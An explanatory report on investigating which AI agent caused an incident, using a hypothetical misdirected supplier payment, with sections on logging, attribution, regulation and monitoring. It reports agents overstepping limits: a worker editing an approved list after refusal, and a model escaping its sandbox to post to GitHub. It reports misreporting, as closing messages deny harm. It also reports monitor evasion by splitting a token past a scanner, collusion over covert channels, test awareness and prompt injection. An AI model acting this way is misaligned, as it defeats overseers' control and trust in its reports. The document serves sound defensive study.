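# Evidence before and after an incident: finding out which AI agent misbehaved

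## What has to be established when one agent among many misbehaves?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as sending messages, editing files or making payments. Organisations increasingly run several agents together, with one handing work to the next. When something goes wrong, somebody has to work out which agent did what, why it happened, and what to change. This work borrows from digital forensics, accident investigation in fields like aviation, and liability law. The field is young, and its basic terms are not yet settled.

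### A payment to the wrong account

A hypothetical company uses four AI agents to pay its suppliers. A planner reads the invoices and assigns the work. Worker A finds the supplier's account number and passes it on. Worker B prepares the transfer. A checker compares the transfer with the paperwork and approves or refuses it. If the checker approves, worker B sends the money. The company owes a supplier $40,000, but the money goes to someone else's account.

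*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent of this kind as a language model plus the surrounding software that lets it work in a loop of planning a step, taking it, observing the result and planning again. A step that reaches outside the model, such as worker B's instruction to the bank, is a tool call. The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for, in this case the company. Each running copy of an agent, with its own task and context, is an agent instance. Workers A and B are two instances of the same model.

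The trace is the ordered record of an agent's inputs, outputs, messages and tool calls. It may include the chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes while working. Worker A might have written "the supplier has changed banks, use the new number" there before passing the number on. That would be a good lead, but a chain of thought may not reflect what caused the action.

The investigator also can't rely on asking worker B what happened. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 publicly reported agent incidents offline and ran current models through them. Among sessions that ended in harm, the model's closing message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 18 of 49 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna.

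### Three questions, three answers

What happened, what caused it and who must answer for it are separate questions. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a design for multi-agent systems that investigators can examine, calls them reconstruction, causal attribution and accountability. It criticizes current practice for treating them as one question when each needs its own standard of evidence.

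Suppose the invoice arrived with a forged email announcing new bank details. Reconstructing what happened is then fairly easy. The checker approved the transfer, worker B sent $40,000 to the wrong account, and the trace matches the bank statement. But worker B did little to cause the error, because it entered the account number it received. The email changed the number, worker A accepted the change, and the checker compared the transfer with the same forged details. Accountability falls on the forger, if he is found, and perhaps on the manager who decided that new bank details needed no phone call.

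In an example from *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), one agent delegates a task to a second, which runs a third-party add-on that fetches sensitive data from an outside service. If the log records only the second agent's call, an auditor can see who executed the step but none of the chain behind it.

Nian and colleagues also ask whether the system complied with policy. This matters because misbehaviour is conduct that breaks a rule or exceeds the authority the agent was given, whether or not harm follows. If the company required a phone call before any change of bank details, worker A misbehaved. If it had no such rule, the company may have lost $40,000 even though no agent misbehaved. If the rule existed but the trace has no field for phone calls, the record can't show whether worker A complied. Nian and colleagues treat "undecidable from the record" as a separate verdict,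 alongside "comply" and "violate". They also prove that one missing field can make a whole class of rules uncheckable, however many events the log contains, though they admit this is not a deep result.

Accountability has to end at a person or an organisation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), investigators need to determine both which system was responsible and under whose authority it was acting. Good surveillance does not establish that authority. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) points out that one can watch an anonymous actor in perfect detail and still have no defendant. Even a name may identify a legal person who is not the responsible one. The four payment agents, for example, might run under the login of a clerk who has never looked at them.

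### Why "which agent?" is an ambiguous question

The company's managers will probably want to know which agent did it. "Worker A" sounds like an answer, but it could mean several things.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) ties an instance to one context window (the text available to the model) and the user who started it. Under this definition, even regenerating a single chat reply creates a new instance. So if worker A crashed at noon and the company restarted it with an empty context, the afternoon's worker A is a different instance with the same name. If it then made three copies of itself to search the mailbox faster, there are five candidates, including the morning's worker A. All five run on the same model, as does worker B.

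How far the problem extends depends on whether the mistake came from one instance's context, in which case worker B is probably sound, or from the model's training, in which case worker B and every other customer's copy have the same weakness. Chan and colleagues note that instances of one model can behave differently because users give them different instructions, an attacker hijacks one, or one malfunctions. Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that such circumstances usually matter more than the model. Across five current models and 108 rebuilt scenarios, differences between scenarios explained 75% of the variance in the rate of harm, and differences between models explained 2%. Blaming the model would therefore explain little about most of those cases, though the models' share might have been larger if the set had included weaker or more varied ones.

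Ordinary identifiers do not tell the candidate agents apart either. User accounts distinguish only between different users' systems, as Chan and colleagues note, so if both workers log in with the company's credentials, the bank sees a single customer. Network addresses can help, but *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that they may not reliably identify an instance.

Identifying the agent responsible is harder when more than one company's systems are involved. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical home assistant that creates seventeen copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection. The copies consult models from other firms, and three months later the FBI arrives to ask about unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection. The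 paper distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties each action to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which sorts the agents into stable units with coherent goals.

Thin identity gives the payments company most of what it needs. Thick identity matters if the law is to penalize agents directly, but the case for doing so rests on the contestable assumption that capable agents will respond to legal penalties much as people and firms do. Even if we reject that assumption, the counting problem remains, because a company that wants to pause the faulty instance still has to find it.

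The payments case is also easy because one organisation governs all four agents, an arrangement Reid and colleagues call singular governance. That organisation can open every trace and stop any agent. When the agents belong to several organisations, no single organisation can do this for all of them.

### Six sources of the same bad transfer

Attribution means linking an action or harm to its source, which may be an agent instance, a step, a model, an operator or an outside attacker. The bank statement would be the same in each version of the case below.

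| Source | How the $40,000 goes astray |
|---|---|
| Forbidden means | Worker A's number is out of date and the checker refuses it. Worker B, under orders to clear every invoice by five o'clock, adds the number to the approved list and tries again. |
| Honest error | Two suppliers have similar names, and worker A looks up the wrong one. |
| Malicious instruction | A document attached to the invoice contains an order to use a different account, and worker A follows it. |
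| Faulty handoff | Worker A passes on an old and a new number and marks the right one. Worker B misreads the message. |
| Bad configuration | Someone has connected the lookup tool to a test copy of the supplier list. Every agent does its job correctly. |
| Malicious operator | An employee who maintains the agents' instructions has put in his own account number. |

Most of these have counterparts in Wang and colleagues' guide to labelling real incidents. "Goal overreach" covers an agent that leaves its scope to reach its goal, "wrong target" covers the wrong recipient, account or amount, and "untrusted instruction" covers text from an email or web page that an agent follows as an order, better known as prompt injection. For handoffs, *AgentRx* (2026), a method for diagnosing agent failures, has a usefully narrow definition in which the agent reasons wrongly about its own or another agent's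 output. Its checklist first rules out outages, blocked access and malformed tool calls. To fit this definition, Worker B must have received the right information and misread it.

Wang and colleagues found 72 incidents that caused real-world harm, 62 of which involved no attacker. A wrong target accounted for 23. Another 21 fell under "unchecked authority", where the agent did roughly what its task asked but took a high-impact step that a human process would have stopped for approval. Goal overreach accounted for 10 and prompt injection for 2. In one case close to the invented one, an agent with a cryptocurrency wallet mistakenly transferred tokens worth about $441,000. The hazard was an amount in the wrong unit.

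These figures are a reasonable guide to where to look first, but they have some large gaps. The selection rules excluded malicious owners and failures of the vendor's own infrastructure, so the counts cannot show how common those are. The catalogue contains only incidents that somebody made public. The labels are also judgements. When another model relabelled the 72 incidents without access to the original labels, it assigned the same root cause to 55.

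Sometimes the agent did not cause the incident. One headline that Wang and colleagues checked blamed an AI agent for deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

An incident can also have several sources at once. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a chain that runs from system factors (training, design, standing instructions) and contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information at hand) to cognitive errors, which are failures in how the agent understands, decides or acts. In the forged-email version, the missing filter on incoming mail is a system factor, the email is a contextual factor, and worker A's acceptance of it is a cognitive error. All three descriptions are correct, but Wang and colleagues needed one label per incident and chose the cause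 closest to the agent's decision. Another investigator could agree on all the facts and file the same incident under the missing filter. Dividing responsibility between the two causes requires a formal test of cause.

### Evidence from before and after the harm

Pre-incident evidence consists of the records and warning signs that people or systems gather before harm occurs. In the payments case, that includes the traces up to the transfer and any alert about an unfamiliar account number. Post-incident evidence is what investigators preserve, recover or produce by experiment after the harm. Examples include the bank's details of the receiving account, a deleted message recovered from a backup, or a rerun of the episode without the forged email.

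Now suppose that the checker refuses the transfer. Under the OECD's definitions, which Ezell and colleagues adopt, this would be a hazard, meaning an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, rather than an incident. No money is missing, the supplier hasn't complained and the bank has no entry, so only pre-incident evidence exists. If the company's software deletes its records of refused transfers every night, the company won't be able to tell an agent that tried fifty times from one that never tried.

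More evidence is available after real harm, but much of it exists only because someone arranged to keep it. The bank keeps its statement regardless, but a faithful rerun needs the original email, each tool's answers and the exact version of the model, all of which the company must have saved. Nian and colleagues recovered some information about responsibility in experiments where the usual logs were missing, so a gap in the log does not always end an investigation. Their general view is still that investigators can collect the evidence that survives but cannot recreate what nobody captured.

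Sardianos and colleagues argue that even careful investigation after an incident can't make up for evidence the system was never set up to produce. Setting up a system in advance to produce that evidence is called forensic readiness. In their design, before the agents start work, the company signs a statement of what the system will record. An investigator who finds no trace for worker A can then check whether the company had promised to keep one. If it had, the missing trace is a reason to suspect tampering or a fault in the logging.

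The evidence is also split between parties. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* that the victim of a harmful agent sees its outward actions, while the firm that hosts the model has the session logs and the account behind them. Neither party alone can connect the actions to the logs and the account. The supplier waiting for its $40,000, for example, knows only that the money hasn't arrived.

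### Each source has its own remedy

Corrective action is any response aimed at the source of misbehaviour, from pausing one instance to retraining a model or sanctioning an operator. *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025) sorts failures by who must repair them: operations engineers handle system faults, machine-learning engineers handle model faults, and agent developers handle coordination faults. In the payments case, a faulty handoff might need only a clearer message format between the workers. A worker that edits the approved list should lose the ability to edit it, and may need further training or replacement.

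A fix aimed at the wrong cause can fail. Wang and colleagues found some direct evidence of this by changing one thing at a time in rebuilt incidents where a model had repeatedly caused harm. Restating the rule in the user's message, which is the natural fix for disobedience, still left harm in 67% to 80% of sessions. Adding a note after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence reduced harm for all five models. The rate fell to 1 session in 40 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, but was as high as 62% among the others. In many of these cases, the agent seems not to have recognised the danger, and restating the rule did little to change that.

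A malicious operator is the clearest example. Even if the company replaced both workers and the checker, the employee could still write his account number into the new agents' instructions.

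## What should be recorded before anything goes wrong?

Since the bank statement can't tell the six versions of the bad transfer apart, the company has to decide beforehand what else to keep.

### From watching agents to explaining failures

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) assessed three kinds of measure. An agent identifier shows other parties that an agent is involved in an interaction, or which agent it is. Real-time monitoring analyses activity as it happens, so the deployer (the firm that runs the agent for its users) can step in. Activity logs keep some of an agent's inputs and outputs for later investigation. The paper offered these as options for study and did not call for their immediate adoption.

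Monitoring does not require logging. As Chan and colleagues point out, a messaging app can delete a harmful text as soon as a filter catches it, without keeping a copy. Similarly, the payments company could block a suspicious transfer and have no record to show an investigator the next day.

In 2025, Ezell and colleagues started with the possible causes of an incident (system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors) and asked what information an investigator would need to test each one. They identified three categories: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools.

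| Category | Record | Causes it helps to identify | Use in the payments case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Standing instructions; logs of the software around the model | System factors | Did the instructions contain the employee's account number? |
| Activity logs | User requests; outside material such as emails | Contextual factors | Did a forged email or a hidden order reach worker A? |
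| Activity logs | The model's reasoning, answers and actions, with times and identifiers | All three | Did worker B misread a correct message? |
| System documentation and access | Documentation, change logs and code | System factors | Did last week's update break the checker? |
| System documentation and access | Model version, settings and access to the model | All three, mainly by allowing a rerun | Does the error recur without the email? |
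| Tool information | Version, permissions, state and errors | Contextual factors | Was the lookup tool connected to a test copy? |

The activity log has to cover the agent's scaffolding as well as its model. Scaffolding is the ordinary software that assembles the model's input and passes its requests to tools. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it doesn't receive all the error messages. The model's reasoning might look sensible in that case, so an investigator would need the scaffolding's log to find out what didn't reach the model.

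They also discuss EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Public information did not show whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's requests, or had recognized the difference and complied anyway. To learn more, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning, though that reasoning may be an unreliable guide.

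Change logs matter because a fault may come from a combination of changes. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem together. Investigators need a list of what changed to form a hypothesis like that. In the payments case, they could also identify the malicious employee from a log of edits to the agents' instructions, if it records who made each edit.

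Ezell and colleagues recommend recording the errors a tool returned, its state before, during and after use, and how the agent gained access to it, such as by using the customer's password or creating its own account. This information would be decisive in the bad-configuration version, where the traces may look normal.

These categories mostly describe the technology. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) add information about the organisation around it: changes to the design after launch, documented safeguards, and who had to approve or escalate what. For the payments company, that would include the manager's decision that new bank details needed no phone call. They also reviewed the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers. Many mentioned logging, but only about half indicated a dedicated process for investigating incidents. Companies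 may do more than they publish.

Neither group tested how much each record improves a diagnosis. The mapping from records to causes is a reasoned proposal, which Ezell and colleagues modelled partly on practice in aviation and other safety-critical industries.

### Five places to record

If worker B writes its own log, a faulty or hijacked worker B produces the evidence about itself. HANSARD, the design that Sardianos and colleagues published in August 2026, therefore puts the recording outside the agents' reach. It has five capture points, which an agent cannot bypass without failing to act at all:

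- **Model invocation:** the system calls the language model.
- **Tool call:** an agent uses a tool.
- **Message:** one agent sends something to another.
- **Memory write:** an agent saves something for later use.
- **Delegation:** an agent hands a task to another.

The recorders at these points are not agents and cannot follow instructions in the text that passes through them. They number their entries so that a missing one leaves a visible gap. In the payments case, investigators can use the record from each point to answer a different question.

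| Missing record | What the investigator can no longer establish |
|---|---|
| Model invocation | Whether worker A had the forged email in front of it when it chose the account number |
| Tool call | Whether worker B added the number to the approved list itself |
| Message | Whether worker A sent the wrong number or the right one reached worker B in a garbled form |
| Memory write | When a wrong number entered the agents' shared notes, and where it came from |
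| Delegation | Which copy of worker A had the task, and who told worker B to clear every invoice by five o'clock |

Some of these records overlap. Worker B's input includes the message from worker A, so an investigator without the message record could still read what worker B received, but she couldn't be sure that worker A had sent it in that form.

Memory is harder to deal with because a saved entry can cause harm much later. Suppose the forged email arrived in March, worker A saved the new number to the shared notes, and the transfer went out in May. The May trace would show worker A taking a number from the company's own notes, which looks proper. Without a record of the March write, the investigator would struggle to connect the number to the email.

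The five points are not enough to identify the malicious operator. He edits worker B's instructions directly, without sending a message between agents or making a tool call. The model-invocation record would show his account number in those instructions, but not who typed it. Identifying that person requires the change log that Ezell and colleagues ask for. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge the wider problem that an effect travelling by a route with no recorder leaves no break in the numbering to reveal it.

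The readiness profile is a statement that the deployer signs and publishes in advance. It lists the channels that the system records and the known channels that it does not. It also specifies the thresholds for live warnings, how long the deployer will keep the evidence, what the deployer will share with other organisations, and what it will save for a rerun, including the random seeds.

The profile also limits what an investigator may claim afterwards. Under the scheme's rules, a deployment with no sealed recording can support only hypotheses. One that lists its recorded channels and saves the material needed for reruns can support a claim about cause. Naming a responsible person or organisation also requires standing arrangements with independent recorders in other organisations. The bank would be an obvious partner for the payments company. These rules come from the scheme rather than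 a court, and they are stricter than many investigators would like.

Sardianos and colleagues call HANSARD "an architecture, not a system", and their paper reports neither an implementation nor a test. They leave open whether this kind of recording would be practical at the speed of a working system.

Recorders may also be hard to fit to the platforms that companies already use. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026), a company paper about its own control software, distinguishes platforms by when outside software can intervene. Some let it check a tool call before the call runs, while others only send it a report afterwards. Wang proposes recording with each approval whether the check could have stopped the action. An entry reading "approved" would be misleading if the bank had already received the transfer when the checker examined it.

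### What makes a record usable

A recorder in the right place can still save the wrong details. *Auditable Agents* (Nian et al., April 2026) divides the recording requirement into five dimensions, each matching something an auditor has to find out.

**Action recoverability** concerns whether an investigator can reconstruct what happened. Suppose the four payment agents take ten actions that matter under company policy, and the log has an entry for each. The action coverage rate is 10/10, or 1. But if reconstructing an action takes five details (the tool, the input, the result, the caller and the approval) and the log keeps only the tool's name, then record fidelity, the average share of necessary details that the log keeps, is 1/5, or 0.2. The investigator can tell which tool each action used, but not its input, result, caller or approval.

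**Lifecycle coverage** is how fully the log records the context, including retries, refusals, approvals and handoffs. In the version where worker B tampers with the approved list, the checker refuses the transfer once and then accepts it. If the log omits the refusal, the payment looks like a routine approval. One measure is the share of phases the log covers. But a score of 0.9 could mean one missing step or a thousand, so Nian and colleagues also count how much is missing. They have no complete way to tell a phase that never happened from one that wasn't recorded, though markers at the start and end of each phase might help.

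**Policy checkability** is the share of rules for which the record shows whether the agents complied. If the company has five rules and the log is enough to check three, the score is 0.6. The measure works only for rules that a machine can check, such as "a change of bank details requires prior approval". A rule against revealing anything that could identify a customer is much harder to check by machine.

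**Responsibility attribution** is the share of actions that an auditor can trace from the component that acted to the person who started the task. **Evidence integrity** concerns whether anyone could have altered the record unnoticed.

Nian and colleagues argue that an audit needs all five, but they don't formally prove that the list is complete. They also don't say how high the scores should be, so a company could calculate them all and still not know whether its records were good enough.

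### How far existing systems fall short

Nian and colleagues support their case with a scan of six open-source agent projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. Their tool, Agent Audit, searched the code for known patterns of weakness without running it. It reported 617 security findings and classed 269 as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the language model without checking it.

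That number is a poor measure of missing records, because the scan looked for security weaknesses. Nian and colleagues argue that a system with such basic faults is unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence. This is plausible, but a program could accept a dangerous command and still log it accurately.

Some of the 617 findings may also be false alarms, so 617 is not a count of confirmed faults. Only 134 fell into the tool's highest confidence tier. When the group used a later version on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, the tool produced 680 raw findings and automatically dismissed 615 as likely false positives. Most of those 615 reflected OpenClaw's deliberate decision to trust its plug-ins, so the same proportion may not apply to the six projects.

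The evidence on speed is more direct. Aegis, another of the group's tools, intercepts a model's tool calls before they run. It examines the input, applies the company's rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human. It also writes a signed record. Across 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. A call to a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds, so the median delay adds less than 1% even to a one-second call.

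In a separate test, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a selected set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). At that rate, a company making 10,000 harmless tool calls a month would get about 120 false alarms.

So delay is a weak objection to recording tool calls. But tool calls are only one of HANSARD's five capture points, and the measurement doesn't cover the overhead of capturing every model invocation, message, memory write and delegation. Aegis identifies the component that made a call, but only part of the chain of delegation behind it.

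The same group built the tools behind both results, and Nian and colleagues say that independent replication would strengthen their case. They have not yet carried out a complete audit, from evidence to verdict, on a single deployed system. They propose that developers publish an "Auditability Card" that answers six questions about their records, including what happens when logs are missing. According to their sample card for Aegis, the system has no built-in way to recover from missing logs.

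### What to keep, and for how long

Storage is probably the smallest cost for a company of this size. Suppose each invoice takes 50 model calls, and each call has an average input of 50,000 tokens (word fragments) at about four bytes each. That makes 10 megabytes per invoice, or 10 gigabytes a month for 1,000 invoices. A provider with millions of customers pays much more, and screenshots take far more space than text.

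Privacy is a harder problem. Worker A reads a mailbox, so its full trace will contain private correspondence. Chan and colleagues warn that as agents do more for people, information about the agents may also reveal information about their users, which governments or deployers could abuse. Data protection law limits what a company may keep. Removing names helps, but Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data treated this way.

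One response is to keep detailed records and restrict who can read them. Chan and colleagues suggest varying how detailed the records are (statistics, records without names, or fully identifiable records) and how many can be read (everything, the results of approved searches, or single records on request). An auditor of the payments company could then open the trace for the disputed invoice without reading the rest of the mailbox.

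Some customers want no record at all. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues noted that OpenAI and Anthropic let approved customers sign agreements under which the provider stored no data by default. The researchers accept that a full investigation may then be impossible, and suggest that strict eligibility rules could at least reduce the risk of misuse.

Trade secrets raise a similar difficulty when the evidence belongs to another firm, such as a model provider that may not want to hand over logs that could expose how its product works. Under HANSARD, each organisation would continuously publish short cryptographic fingerprints of its log and disclose the contents only under legal process. The fingerprints are small enough to keep for years. However, a fingerprint can only confirm that a surviving log is authentic, so it is of little use to the supplier waiting for its $40,000 once the provider has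 deleted the contents.

A company that can't keep every trace might keep a sample, which works well for studying common behaviour but badly for investigating a rare accident. If the payments company keeps traces for a random 10% of payments, it has a one-in-ten chance of having the one it needs. If it samches each of the four agents independently at 10%, the chance of having all four traces for the same payment is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

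The company could instead record only significant actions, another option Chan and colleagues mention. The transfer would qualify, but worker A's lookup of an account number might not, and the error began there. It seems better to decide what to record based on what the agents can do. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer when agents help with financial decisions or have access to accounts that can make purchases. By the same logic, the company could keep the whole trace of any run that can end in a payment.

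How long a company should keep the records depends on how long harm can go unnoticed. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default period that the company extends if it needs to investigate. They cite Anthropic, which in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after it detected a violation of its usage policies. If a supplier waits 45 days to complain, 30 days would be too short, because the company wouldn't know anything was wrong in time to extend the period.

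### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The high-risk category includes AI for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name, to keep those logs. Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer, which uses the system. Each must keep the automatically generated logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise.

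These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Sardianos and colleagues consider six months short, given how long intruders can go unnoticed and how long lawsuits take. They also object that the Act assumes an operator controls its own logs, when several organisations could each keep their part of the record for the required time and none would have all of it.

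Many business agents will fall outside these rules. Paying suppliers is not one of the listed uses, so the Act's six-month minimum would probably not apply to the four payment agents, even after December 2027.

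## Which signs can reveal an attempt before harm is done?

The records described so far help an investigator after the money has gone. The payments company could also check some of them while its agents are working, when it can still stop the transfer. It can learn different things from the model's behaviour in tests, one agent's preparations, and an attempt that has already begun.

### Disposition, preparation and attempts

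Evidence of disposition is what a model did in tests. Suppose workers A and B run on the same model, and it edited an approved list without permission in 3 of 100 test runs. If the tests resemble real work, the company can expect the same in roughly 3% of similar runs. But it can't tell from that figure whether worker B's run on Tuesday will be one of them, or whether worker A or worker B is more likely to do it.

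The tests may also miss what happens in real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work alone for long periods. It often kept looking for a way out of its sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what an agent can reach, where earlier models had given up. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this behavior. In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but the rules of the public contest it was working on called for a submission to GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted its results on GitHub.

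Another difficulty is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. Forkast, a trade news site, reported that Apollo Research found signs of this in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. This makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring, though it doesn't prove that recognising the test changed how the model behaved.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026 after studying internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR gave little weight to benchmarks of how readily models misbehave or to staged demonstrations, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

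Signs of preparation are evidence about a particular instance of an agent. The agent might test what it can access, acquire a password, or open an unplanned channel to other agents. These steps make a later attempt easier, but they do not show that one will follow, because an agent looking for a missing file may take the same first steps as one looking for something to steal. In one session at OpenAI, a model noticed that a resource was missing and began logging in to the same user's other machines. It also tried, unsuccessfully, to reach other employees' machines. OpenAI saw no good reason for this but judged it low-severity.

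An unplanned channel is more suspicious if the company separated the agents on purpose. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) notes that before the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, OpenAI's agents built such channels between sandboxes and used them to coordinate attacks. But a lack of preparation proves little. Worker B, for example, doesn't need to acquire access to the bank because the company has already given it access.

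An attempt is in progress when worker B adds the refused account number to the approved list and resubmits the transfer. This is the strongest evidence about that instance, but it may leave only seconds to act. It also doesn't establish the motive, since worker B could be following instructions hidden in an email.

Some attempts are visible only across several steps, so a monitor that examines each step alone could miss them. In another of OpenAI's cases, a model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a scanner detected a login token and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and joined them when the program ran, so the scanner never encountered the whole token.

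### HANSARD's three live indicators

HANSARD, the recording design described earlier, includes three indicators that software can calculate from the capture points' records while the agents are running.

One sign is a gap in the numbering of a channel's messages. If worker B receives messages 41, 42 and 44 from worker A, the software can detect that 43 is missing as soon as 44 arrives and raise an alarm. The gap doesn't show what message 43 contained, or whether someone deleted it or the recorder failed. And if the last message before a transfer goes missing, no gap appears until another message follows, which could be too late to stop the transfer.

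Another sign is untrusted content entering trusted memory without a check. In the earlier example of the forged email that arrived in March, the recorder would label the email's text as untrusted, and the agents couldn't change the label. When worker A saved the new number, the software would check whether the number depended on the email and whether the record contained any verification, such as a logged phone call to the supplier. If it found no verification, the software would raise an alarm two months before the transfer.

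The software has to estimate that dependence quickly, mostly from similarities in wording. It can easily match an account number but would have more trouble with a paraphrased instruction. Sardianos and colleagues accept such estimates only as a guide to which connections an investigator should test with a rerun.

The remaining sign is a pending action that could come from any of several interchangeable agents. Suppose three copies of worker A have each independently found the wrong account number, and any of three copies of worker B could submit the transfer. Before the money leaves, the software traces the recorded connections backwards, looking for a single step that every route passes through and whose removal would stop the transfer. It finds none, because another copy could always take over, so it raises an alarm. If all the copies had read the number from one saved note, every route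 would pass through that note and the software would raise no alarm.

This indicator is meant to catch an adversary who spreads a harmful act over many agents so that no single agent is a but-for cause (one without which the harm would not have happened). But companies also run identical copies of an agent so that work can continue when one fails. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen threshold would either overwhelm staff with alarms or never trigger any.

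An alarm from any of these indicators triggers a review, not a finding of guilt. The system can hold the transfer until a person approves it, or isolate the suspicious note so that no agent uses it. The recorders also log every intervention. The design is untested, so nobody knows how often its alarms would be right.

### What METR's 44 incidents show

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 real cases in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention. METR collected them for its Frontier Risk Report, finding 18 in its own tests and 24 in public documents, mostly Anthropic's reports on its models. Companies shared the other two anonymously.

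METR scored each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its scope) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Twenty-five of the 44 incidents involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if companies had applied it.

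That conclusion may be too optimistic about misbehaviour in general, because the catalogue probably omits cases that left no evidence. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

The catalogue is also of limited use for prediction because it includes no runs by harmless agents for comparison. Even if most of the 44 agents had tested the limits of their access beforehand, the company would still need to know how many harmless agents do the same.

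The report found more broadly that when agents faced hard tasks, they routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete the task or appear to complete it. METR knew of no cases outside artificial scenarios in which agents took egregious actions to gain long-term power. This suggests that the payments company should watch an agent most closely when it is stuck. A refused transfer and a five o'clock deadline are reasons for concern even before worker B breaks a rule.

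### Monitoring actions and reasoning

A monitor is software, often another language model, that scores an agent's behaviour for signs of misbehaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, lists what a monitor might use: the prompt, the agent's actions, its final output, its chain of thought, or the model's internal activity.

METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) describes one way to test a monitor. The agent receives an ordinary software task and, in some runs, a secret side task. METR estimates that the six ordinary tasks would take people between two minutes and four hours. The monitor receives a transcript without the side-task instructions and scores it between 0 and 1. METR sets the alarm threshold so that the monitor wrongly flags 5% of innocent runs, then measures how many side tasks it catches.

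Access to an agent's reasoning can help a monitor detect an attempt. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) compared monitors with and without this access, and reports that it improved detection when an agent revealed the side task in its reasoning but its tool calls gave no sign of it. The researchers still used actions alone in their main tests, because the reasoning may be unavailable or unfaithful.

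*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested small models that repeat their internal computation before producing each word. Monitors given only the models' actions generally scored much lower than those given the reasoning, but results varied widely. On a legal-judgment task, the action-only score stayed above 95% for the larger model but fell from 93% to 32% for the smaller one when the researchers doubled the number of repetitions.

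In the payments case, an action monitor could catch worker B editing the approved list. A reasoning monitor might catch worker B slightly earlier, when it writes that it will add the refused number and try again. Neither would help much if worker A had confused two suppliers with similar names, because its reasoning would contain no plan to break a rule.

The Frontier Risk Report has some evidence that an agent's planning can reveal an attempt. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But METR judged that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

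After its own incidents, OpenAI built a monitor in response that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. To test it, the company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low-severity. OpenAI gave no catch rate, and the model didn't necessarily repeat its original misbehaviour in each replay.

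These tests do not provide a general detection rate. Davies and Bearman (2026) point out in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish comparisons of monitors with and without access to reasoning, but their tasks, conditions and measures differ. The reasoning can also become less informative from one model to the next, as OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra.

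### Detecting agents that collude

Collusion can be harder to detect because each agent's messages may look harmless. Rose and colleagues therefore used probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text). They scored each agent with a probe, then combined the scores into one for the group.

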